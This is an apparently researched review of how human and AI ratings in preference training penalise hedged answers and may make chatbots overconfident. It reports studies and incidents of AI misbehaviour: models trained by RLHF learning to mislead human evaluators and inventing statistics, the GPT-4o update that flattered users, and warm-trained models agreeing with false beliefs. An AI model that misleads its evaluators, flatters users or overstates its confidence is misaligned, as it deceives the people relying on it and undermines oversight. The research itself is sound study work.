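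Since November 2025, Arena has also had separate rankings for medicine and healthcare, legal and government questions, and business and finance. Neither Arena nor Scale AI lists confidence among the features it adjusts for. A researcher with access to the answers could count the words that express doubt and the words that express certainty, and add a term for each to the ranking model.

### Length control with an AI judge

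AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the human voters. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to correct a version in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of its own. In that version, telling a model to give as much detail as possible could raise its score.

They fitted a formula with three parts: the strength of the model, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the request. The length part levels off, so the second 1,000 extra words matter less than the first. They then set the length difference to zero and calculated what the win rate would have been.

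| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The adjustment removed most of the benefit of long answers and about two thirds of the penalty for concise ones. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20 places in the ranking as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Some length bias may remain, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's adjusted win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when the requested length changed. But requesting a different length can also change the content, so this doesn't prove that the adjustment failed.

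Dubois and colleagues found that their method raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that AlpacaEval had rewarded length more than people do. The higher correlation can't show that the new ranking is free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control and its own ranking favoured longer answers.

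### How a 70% win rate can shrink

Suppose raters compare an AI's answers with doctors' answers to 1,000 health questions and prefer the AI's answer 70% of the time. The AI's answer is twice as long as the doctor's in 600 of the pairs and about the same length in the other 400.

| | Pairs | AI wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer twice as long | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| About equal length | 400 | 220 | 55% |
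| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

To fit the formula above, let L be 1 when the AI's answer is twice as long and 0 when the lengths are equal. In the equal-length pairs, the AI's strength exceeds the doctors' by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. In the unequal pairs, this difference plus the effect of length, γ, must equal ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.39, so γ is about 1.19. Setting L to 0 for every pair gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%, which removes 15 of the AI's 20 points above an even split.

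The adjustment is fair if the extra length is padding. But the longer answers may have won because they told people which symptoms need urgent care, and the adjustment would still treat those wins as an effect of length. Suppose an editor cuts only the padding from the 600 longer answers, and new raters still choose them 75% of the time. The AI would then win 450 of those pairs and 220 of the others, or 67% overall. Padding would account for three percentage points of the original 70%, whereas the regression removed 15.

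LMSYS gives the example of a worked solution to a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. The formula also can't predict what an AI would leave out of a shorter answer. Using it means assuming that the answer would be just as good at half the length, which may be true of a chatty reply about a cold but not of an explanation of who is exempt from a law.

Adjusting for length can even raise the score of bad answers because they are short. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the baseline and were about as long. The cut answers lost, but a simple version of the formula attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that limits how much the formula can attribute to length lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three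 times the unadjusted rate.

Adjusting for confidence carries the same risk. Someone who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses will usually say so without a hedge, so correct answers may sound more confident than incorrect ones. A formula that includes tone but not accuracy could then attribute wins to tone when the answers won because they were right. Adding expert accuracy scores to the formula would help separate the two effects. But where few answers are both confident and wrong, researchers will learn little about how much raters like confidence itself, even from a very large set of comparisons, and will have to write confident, wrong answers for an experiment.

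## Testing whether the reward model penalises uncertainty

Testing how a reward model scores confident wrong answers is much cheaper than paying people to rate them, because the model can score thousands of answers in minutes and gives the same text the same score every time. The results are also more directly relevant to training, since in RLHF the language model learns from the reward model's scores and not directly from the raters.

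### How the test works

The researcher takes a question with a known answer, writes a right answer and a wrong one, and makes a copy of each that opens with the same hedge. The reward model then scores all four. In this made-up result, the hedge is "I'm not sure, but I think":

| Answer | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right: "Antibiotics don't work on viruses." | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong: "Antibiotics work on viruses." | 1.3 | 0.2 |

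Hedging lowers the score by 1.1 points in both rows. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted 75% chance that a rater would pick the plain version of either answer. A plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one, so scoring it higher isn't necessarily a fault. But the plain wrong answer (1.3) also outscores the hedged right one (0.9), which is a problem because a language model trained on these scores would get a higher reward for stating the error flatly than for giving the truth with some doubt.

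In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say a good reward model should rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last. The invented scores break this order twice because they don't put the plain wrong answer last.

Another version of the test keeps the answer's wording the same and adds a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" at the end. Both versions need a control of the same length, such as a neutral opening, because a hedge can double the length of a one-line answer.

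### What raters chose, and what the reward model learned

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The test paired questions about the capitals of countries with only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", with no city named.

| Wording | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Booster | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

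The reward model scored plain statements highest, boosters more than three points lower, and hedges nearly three points below boosters. If it had learned to reward certainty, boosters should have scored highest.

The researchers then counted hedges and boosters in four preference datasets used to train this reward model.

| | Texts that were chosen | Texts that were rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |
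| Contained a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Boosters were slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with boosters. The paper concludes that raters were biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

This corrects the common summary that raters reward certainty. A developer who believed that summary might delete words like "definitely" from the training data, which would leave the penalty for hedges in place. The counts also suggest a simpler reading than the paper's. Boosters did about as badly as hedges against plain statements, so raters seem to have slightly preferred plain statements to both. Only the direct comparison of hedges with boosters suggests that raters particularly disliked hedges.

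A model trained on such choices could still sound too sure. In the paper's test of which phrases people rely on, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosters such as "certainly". A chatbot that has only learned to drop its hedges will therefore seem certain to most readers.

The raters' preference was also weak. They chose about 47% of the texts with hedges and 48% of those with boosters. The reward model's scores, taken at face value, predict that a plain statement would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. Some of this mismatch probably comes from the test itself, since the reward model was trained on complete answers but scored fragments in this test.

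### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers. They took a public set of paired answers, one labelled chosen and one rejected, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). An instruction at the start explained the scale.

When the two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was a chosen or a rejected one. When the chosen answer had the low confidence score and the rejected answer had the high one, the reward models rated the rejected answer above the chosen one much more often than they did without scores. The bias was weaker but still present when the researchers left out the instruction, which suggests that part of the effect depends on telling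 the reward model what the score means.

Leng and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects training. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, in several ways and asked each version to give a confidence score with its answers. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions on accounting, law, medicine and teaching. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence.

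| Training | Llama gap | Llama accuracy | Mistral gap | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.1 | 48.0% | 41.3 | 50.3% |
| Standard | 40.8 | 50.5% | 43.0 | 49.9% |
| Standard reward model, with some prompts asking for confidence | 49.5 | 50.1% | 45.7 | 48.7% |
| Corrected reward model, with the same kind of prompts | 38.5 | 50.2% | 37.2 | 50.2% |
| Corrected reward calculation | 33.2 | 48.0% | 36.9 | 50.5% |

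The paper says that standard preference training made calibration worse, but its figures are mixed. Across six sets of questions that the models answered directly, the calibration gap shrank on four for Llama. It grew on five for Mistral, by less than two points each time.

The third row is more informative. Standard training didn't ask the models for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could have little effect. When some of the training prompts asked for a score, Llama's gap grew to 49.5 points. With the same kind of prompts but a corrected reward model, the gap was 38.5 points. Since the reward model is the main difference between those two rows, this is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overstate its confidence.

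To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further on copies of answers with high and low confidence scores. The model learned to reward chosen answers more when their stated confidence was high, and rejected answers more when it was low.

Their other method keeps the original reward model and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r for what is left, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards. The final reward is

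r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer's reward is one point above average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward, while stating 10% takes 0.8 away. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed, so the model gains by admitting doubt.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true. Both treat answers that raters liked, or that the reward model scores highly, as deserving confidence. If raters had preferred the wrong answer about green mucus and antibiotics, the correction would teach the model to state it with more confidence. Rewards based on accuracy avoid this, but they need questions with checkable answers.

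The corrected models were also still badly overconfident, since a 33-point gap is large. Llama's confidence scores remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on these professional questions. In every version, a right answer would have scored higher than a wrong one between 49% and 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The correction mostly lowered the model's confidence in all its answers, which narrows the gap but doesn't help users identify which answers to check.

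Ratings of general helpfulness barely changed. On a test of 80 conversations scored out of 10, Llama got 8.00 after standard training, 8.05 with the corrected reward model and 7.87 with the corrected calculation. Leng and colleagues also adapted the first method to DPO. For Mistral, the adapted version reduced the gap on the professional questions from 43.2 to 25.7 points, although ordinary DPO on the same extra data also reduced it, to 36.5.

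### When a plain wrong answer beats a hedged right one

Fein and colleagues ran the four-answer test on five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. Hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and plain answers began "The answer is". The table gives results for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, before and after a correction.

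| Reward model | Scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one | Scored the hedged right answer above a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% |
| DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% |

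Before the correction, every reward model usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging. The same was true on three other sets of questions, except that AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. Skywork-Llama-8B led the public ranking, yet it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one less than half the time.

Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6. The paper's text gives the average as "22.6%", but its detailed results use percentage points. A reward model that was right 75% of the time would fall to about 52% if it lost 22.6 points, but only to about 58% if it lost 22.6% of its accuracy.

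DeBERTa is the same OpenAssistant reward model that gave hedged fragments such low scores in *Relying on the Unreliable*. With complete answers, it had the smallest penalty of the five models, which supports the suspicion that fragments exaggerated the effect. But DeBERTa is poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so it had less accuracy to lose.

The correction works inside the reward model. Before producing its single score, a reward model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from each new answer before calculating its score:

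h_new = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new list is (0, 4). The part that reflected the hedge is gone and the rest is unchanged. The method requires no retraining, and a few hundred examples are enough to find the direction p.

After the correction, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by less than four points for every reward model, and two did slightly better with the hedge. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models was 70.1% both before and after. The correction also carried over to ordinary answers. It changed which answer scored higher in 257 cases on that test, and an AI judge rated the newly favoured answers as more uncertain (3.29 out of 10, against 2.40).

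Removing the penalty also made the reward model's preference between plain and hedged answers depend more on whether it had originally ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked them correctly, it scored the plain right answer above its hedged version 99.7% of the time before the correction and 65.4% afterwards. Where it had ranked them wrongly, the figure fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The corrected model therefore tended to score hedges higher on questions it got wrong, where hedges are most useful. But it also scored the hedged version higher for about a third of the right answers it had ranked correctly, and in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedges on right answers made people less accurate.

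Stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. Applying the correction at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, presumably because that model's preference for high confidence was already somewhat related to whether it was right. A developer would need to check the strength of the correction separately for each reward model.

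These results come from questions with a single right answer and one kind of hedge, the first-person "I'm not entirely sure". People in the sports studies liked percentages, so a reward model that penalised percentages as heavily as this hedge would be harsher than they were. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so we don't yet know whether the correction would make a chatbot less overconfident.

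### AI judges and hedged answers

If AI models do the rating, a penalty for hedging could enter the training data without anyone choosing it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five AI judges for such a penalty. In one task, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and had to say whether the model's answer was correct. The table covers GPT-4 answers that people had marked as correct.

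| Judge | No marker | Booster | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The smaller judge accepted fewer than half of the correct answers when they were hedged, even though it had the reference answer. It also rejected 87.2% of wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 46.8%, but only because it rejected hedged answers in general. The larger judge was much less affected. Across the study, the effect was smaller in more capable models, so judges built on today's models may do better.

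In a second task, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. One question was to name the first prime number above 50. The right answer, 53, included the words "I'm not sure", while the wrong answer, 51, was stated with a high degree of certainty. The researchers also added hedges to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's. The judges switched to the weaker model in over 30% of cases. A developer who ranked models this way could easily pick the model that hedged less.

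Human judges, by contrast, based their verdicts on whether the answers were correct. They had been asked to decide which answer was correct, not which one they liked, so raters may still dislike hedges. Somebody can mark "I'm not sure, but 53" as correct and still prefer to read "53". The judges' verdicts do suggest that asking raters about correctness separately, as some of the studies of professional advice did, could keep a dislike of hedging out of at least that part of the ratings.

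### Where the penalty comes from

The most obvious explanation is that raters dislike hedges and the reward model learned this from them. Kim and colleagues' participants were less keen to use an AI that said "I'm not sure", so people do dislike some wordings. But the raters' choices in *Relying on the Unreliable* show only a slight preference against hedges, and one of the four datasets is described as synthetic, so people may not have made all of those choices.

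Even that slight lean might reflect the quality of the answers rather than a dislike of hedging. Models often hedge when they don't know the answer, so hedged answers in the training data may be worse. When the same researchers asked nine chatbots from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53%. If raters ignored wording, picked a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, and chose at random when both were right or both were wrong, hedged answers with that accuracy would win about 46% of comparisons with boosted ones. The raters' actual choices imply roughly 46% to 48%, depending on how one reads "8% less often". A difference in accuracy alone could therefore produce the whole effect, although the preference data contained other kinds of questions and nobody knows how accurate its hedged answers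 were.

Training the reward model may then exaggerate the raters' preference, but some tests can make the exaggeration look larger than it is. If raters chose plain answers 54% of the time, a reward model that had learned this perfectly would score the plain answer about 0.16 higher in every pair. A test that only counts which version scores higher would then show a 100% preference. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a strong penalty for hedging, because the penalty had to outweigh whatever preference the reward model had learned for right answers over wrong ones. But where the scores for right and wrong answers are close, even a small penalty could lower accuracy. Researchers should report the size of the penalty alongside the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers.

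The AI judges' mistakes suggest that models can penalise hedges without having been fitted to a particular set of ratings. The smaller Llama judge was given the reference answer and asked whether the response was correct, so a preference for plain answers shouldn't have affected its judgement. It may have treated an unsure answer as a wrong one. But its developer had also used preference training, so the penalty could still have originated with raters.

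There is good evidence that reward models penalise "I'm not sure", but the cause is not established. To investigate it, researchers could have experts mark the accuracy of the answers in a preference dataset, then look only at pairs in which both answers are right and one is hedged. If raters still reject the hedged answer, they dislike hedging itself. If they don't, but a reward model trained on the full dataset still penalises hedging, the penalty comes either from differences in how often hedged and plain answers are right in the data or from the training. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a second reward model on data in which hedged and plain answers are right equally often.

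Counting phrases from a fixed list may also miss other ways of expressing doubt, such as asking the user a question or making the answer conditional on missing facts. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, presents a method for learning readable descriptions of preference data, which could help researchers find such features before testing each one.

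## Testing whether training on ratings makes a model overconfident

A reward model that penalises hedges will push a chatbot to sound surer, but the chatbot becomes more overconfident only if its accuracy doesn't rise as much as its expressed confidence. How hard training pushes also matters, because it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

### How a slight preference can grow

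RLHF maximises an answer's average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The probabilities that achieve this maximum are

p_new ∝ p_start × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose raters choose a confident version of an answer over a hedged one 55% of the time, close to the slight lean against hedges that *Relying on the Unreliable* found in preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the confident version's reward is then higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If a model sounded confident half the time before training, its odds rise from 1 to 1 to 7.4 to 1, so it sounds confident about 88% of the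 time afterward.

| β | Confident answers after training, if raters prefer them 55% of the time | If raters prefer them 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99% |

With β at 1, the model sounds confident exactly as often as raters prefer confident answers, and with a smaller β, it sounds confident more often than that.

These numbers are illustrative and assume that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that nothing else about the answers affects the reward. Developers may stop training well before the optimum, which would weaken the effect. A reward model that overestimates the preference would strengthen it.

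Suppose also that the model is right 70% of the time both before and after training. At the start, only half of its answers are confident, so all of those could be right. Once 88% are confident, at least 18 in every 100 answers must be confident and wrong.

### When confidence pays despite the errors

Raters may like a confident tone and still punish a confident mistake if they notice it. Let c be the bonus in reward that an answer gets for sounding confident, p the chance that it is right, and q the chance that a rater notices if it is wrong. Let a be the extra reward that the answer loses when a rater catches a confident error instead of a hedged one. On average, the confident tone costs (1 − p) × q × a, so it pays when

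c > (1 − p) × q × a

With p at 0.7 and a at 2, a model gains from sounding confident only if the bonus exceeds 0.18 when raters notice 30% of errors, or 0.54 when they notice 90%. The 55% preference in the example above gives a bonus of 0.20, which is enough with the less careful raters but far too small with the others.

The formula also gives the chance of being right above which confidence raises an answer's expected rating. With the same bonus and penalty, that chance must be above 67% if raters notice 30% of errors, and above 89% if they notice 90%. If they notice only 10%, confidence raises the expected rating of any answer with a chance above zero.

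Lay raters often can't check an answer about a drug or a tax rule, so q is probably low for these questions. For example, participants in Shekar and colleagues' study rated inaccurate medical answers nearly as highly as accurate ones. Confidence may lower q further. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study reported errors in assertive answers at about an eleventh of the true rate. If q were that low, a preference of just over 51% would be enough to favor confidence in the example.

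A model can apply this rule to each answer only if something inside it distinguishes its likely mistakes from its other answers. Otherwise, training will push all its answers towards whichever tone scores higher on average.

### Calibration before and after training

The best-known comparison is of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report as evidence that instruction tuning (training on example answers to requests) and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests before those stages.

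In such tests, "confidence" usually means the probability a model gives to each option, which users don't see. This probability can also be close to the model's actual accuracy after release. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. OpenAI had used preference training for both models, so this training doesn't always lead to severe overconfidence on medical questions.

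*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the training stages more clearly. It compares three versions of Mistral 7B: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on example answers, and one that then went through DPO as well. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. All three came from the same original model, so differences in size or original training text can't explain the result.

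The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training use a "proper" loss, a score that a model can optimise only by matching the true probabilities, while DPO doesn't. This explanation doesn't involve raters liking confidence. The paper also measures confidence by how consistently a model gives answers with the same meaning, not by how sure they sound.

A made-up example shows how preference training could raise this kind of confidence even if raters ignored tone. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the starting model gives each half the time. Raters prefer the right answer by 60% to 40% on seven questions in ten, and the wrong one by the same margin on the other three. With β at 0.1, training makes the model give the preferred answer about 98% of the time on every question. Its accuracy rises from 50% to about 69%, but its consistency rises from 50% to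 about 98%. As in OpenAI's report, calibration gets worse while accuracy improves, even though neither answer sounds more confident than before.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training improves answers or only people's opinion of them. In the main task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model with two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In a second task, another model wrote programs and was rewarded according to whether they passed two simple tests, because the researchers had found that people check programs in much the same way.

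People then judged whether the models' answers were correct. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they didn't know whether an answer was produced before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
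| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved of more of their answers. In the second row, people did worse than chance after training. They used their full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

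Training lowered q in the earlier formula. People rejected about 53% of the wrong answers before training with Chatbot Arena votes and about 30% afterwards. With p at 0.7 and a at 2, the bonus needed for confidence to be worthwhile would fall from 0.32 to 0.18. A 55% preference for confidence would be enough only after training. This comparison is rough because some people may have rejected wrong answers by guessing.

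Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers didn't measure how sure the answers sounded, so the experiment isn't direct evidence of overconfidence. In one of their examples, the model opens with "I think" both before and after training, but after training its supporting evidence includes statistics that the researchers say it made up. The trained models also contradicted themselves less and wrote programs that were harder to read. Counting hedges would miss these changes, so a study of preference training should also ask people to judge wrong answers and record how often they accept them.

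### Training a model to be warm

Raters also like warmth, and training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot answers from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer answers.

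On average, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. The increase reached 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' example, someone writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees with them. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for questions without these additions.

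Two checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. Three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same answers did about as well as the original models or better. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways too.

The researchers measured the models' accuracy but not their confidence, and they didn't use ratings to train them. But if a model is wrong more often after being trained to be warm, and still sounds just as sure, it has become more overconfident. Preference training could therefore cause overconfidence by rewarding warmth, even if raters didn't care how sure an answer sounded. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models trained on real ratings and measure how confident their answers are.

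### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave user feedback more influence. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, so OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In its longer account, OpenAI said it believed the update's new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with changes to memory and training data, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

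Some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore tend to do well in the trial, even if its answers had got worse.

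This is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to a harmful change in a real product, but it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a version of the model trained without the thumbs reward. It also didn't report a measure of calibration. Sycophancy and overconfidence need separate tests, because a chatbot that tells someone their mistaken legal theory is right may sound too sure, but it can also agree in cautious terms.

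### Other causes of overconfidence

A model can state falsehoods without any preference training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. For example, suppose a model gives one filing deadline a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities are well calibrated. It will name the second deadline in 40% of its answers. If the legal texts it learned from state deadlines without qualification, the model will too, and the reader won't see its uncertainty.

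Tests of AI models can also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that many influential tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to train the model to guess. Such tests mainly discourage a model from declining to answer. They don't directly reward a word like "definitely", since "I'm not sure, but 53" should earn the same point as "53".

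Reinforcement learning that scores only whether an answer is right also doesn't teach a model to match its tone to its accuracy, because a correct answer earns the same score however sure it sounds. This training neither rewards nor penalises a confident tone, so any overconfidence from earlier stages could remain.

Part of a chatbot's overconfidence may also come from learning to hold conversations. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes research in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

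### A comparison that would separate the causes

A developer could save a copy of a model after each stage of training and give every copy the same questions about health, law and money. If the model were already overconfident before preference training, ratings couldn't be the only cause. The developer could then train several copies from that point:

| Reward for the copy | What the copy would help to test |
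|---|---|
| The original ratings | Whether preference training makes the model more overconfident |
| The same ratings, adjusted so that confident and hedged answers win equally often when equally accurate | Whether the raters' preference for confidence is responsible |
| Experts' marks of right or wrong, with nothing for "I don't know" | Whether scoring only correctness has the same effect |
| The same marks, with some credit for "I don't know" | Whether the lack of credit for admitting ignorance matters |

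The most important comparison is between the first two copies. If the first became much more overconfident than the second, that would be strong evidence that the raters' preference for confidence was the cause. If both became equally overconfident, the cause would have to be something else they share, such as a reward for warmth or the way training makes answers more consistent. Leng and colleagues came close to this design by comparing training with a biased reward model to training with a corrected one, but they tested stated confidence scores, which ordinary answers rarely include.

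For each copy, the developer should measure accuracy, how sure the answers sound, and how consistent they are when the same question is repeated. If only consistency increases, that would suggest the effect in the made-up example of right and wrong answers. If only confident wording increases, that would suggest a change in tone. The developer should also train every copy by the same amount and with the same β, because a copy that moved further from the starting model could become more overconfident for that reason alone.

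### What current models' wording conveys

Studies from 2026 suggest that a model's choice of hedge is a poor guide to its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the statement. They averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think".

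The averages were only a rough guide to the confidence behind new answers. For GPT-5, estimates based on the confidence behind each phrase in one set of questions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 on a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were only 8 and 12 points, but the confidence behind its phrases also varied very little from one phrase to another.

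Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges. A reader can learn something from whether this model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses. The study doesn't show whether the models were overconfident, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

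Models also struggle to put someone else's uncertainty into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of numerical predictions about events such as floods and cancer. For each set, the models chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching phrases to likelihood, but only 0.37 for certainty. Measuring uncertainty by the spread of the predictions raised the certainty score to 0.57. Compared with the meanings that experts give the phrases, all nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average.

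The low scores for certainty may exaggerate the problem. The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", and they lost points for not using all seven options. But even the most uncertain predictions were fairly precise, with a typical spread of about seven percentage points around the middle of the scale, so a person might reasonably not have called any of them "completely uncertain" either.

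In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. An AI judge scored each step from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounded.

| Questions | DeepSeek-R1-8B: right | Decisiveness | QwQ-32B: right | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
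| Graduate-level science | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Very hard expert questions | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded as decisive on the expert questions, where it was nearly always wrong, as on the legal ones, where it was usually right. QwQ-32B sounded less decisive on the expert questions, but only slightly. A decisiveness of 0.68 doesn't mean the model claims a 68% chance of being right, so the table can't measure overconfidence exactly. The scores also cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, which is the part many users read.

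Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions trained on long examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. On the graduate-level questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The Qwen model changed similarly. The reasoning versions questioned and corrected themselves more often, but they were no less confident by the researchers' internal measures. Later training can therefore hide an earlier change in how sure a model sounds, so testing only the finished model could miss an effect of the ratings.

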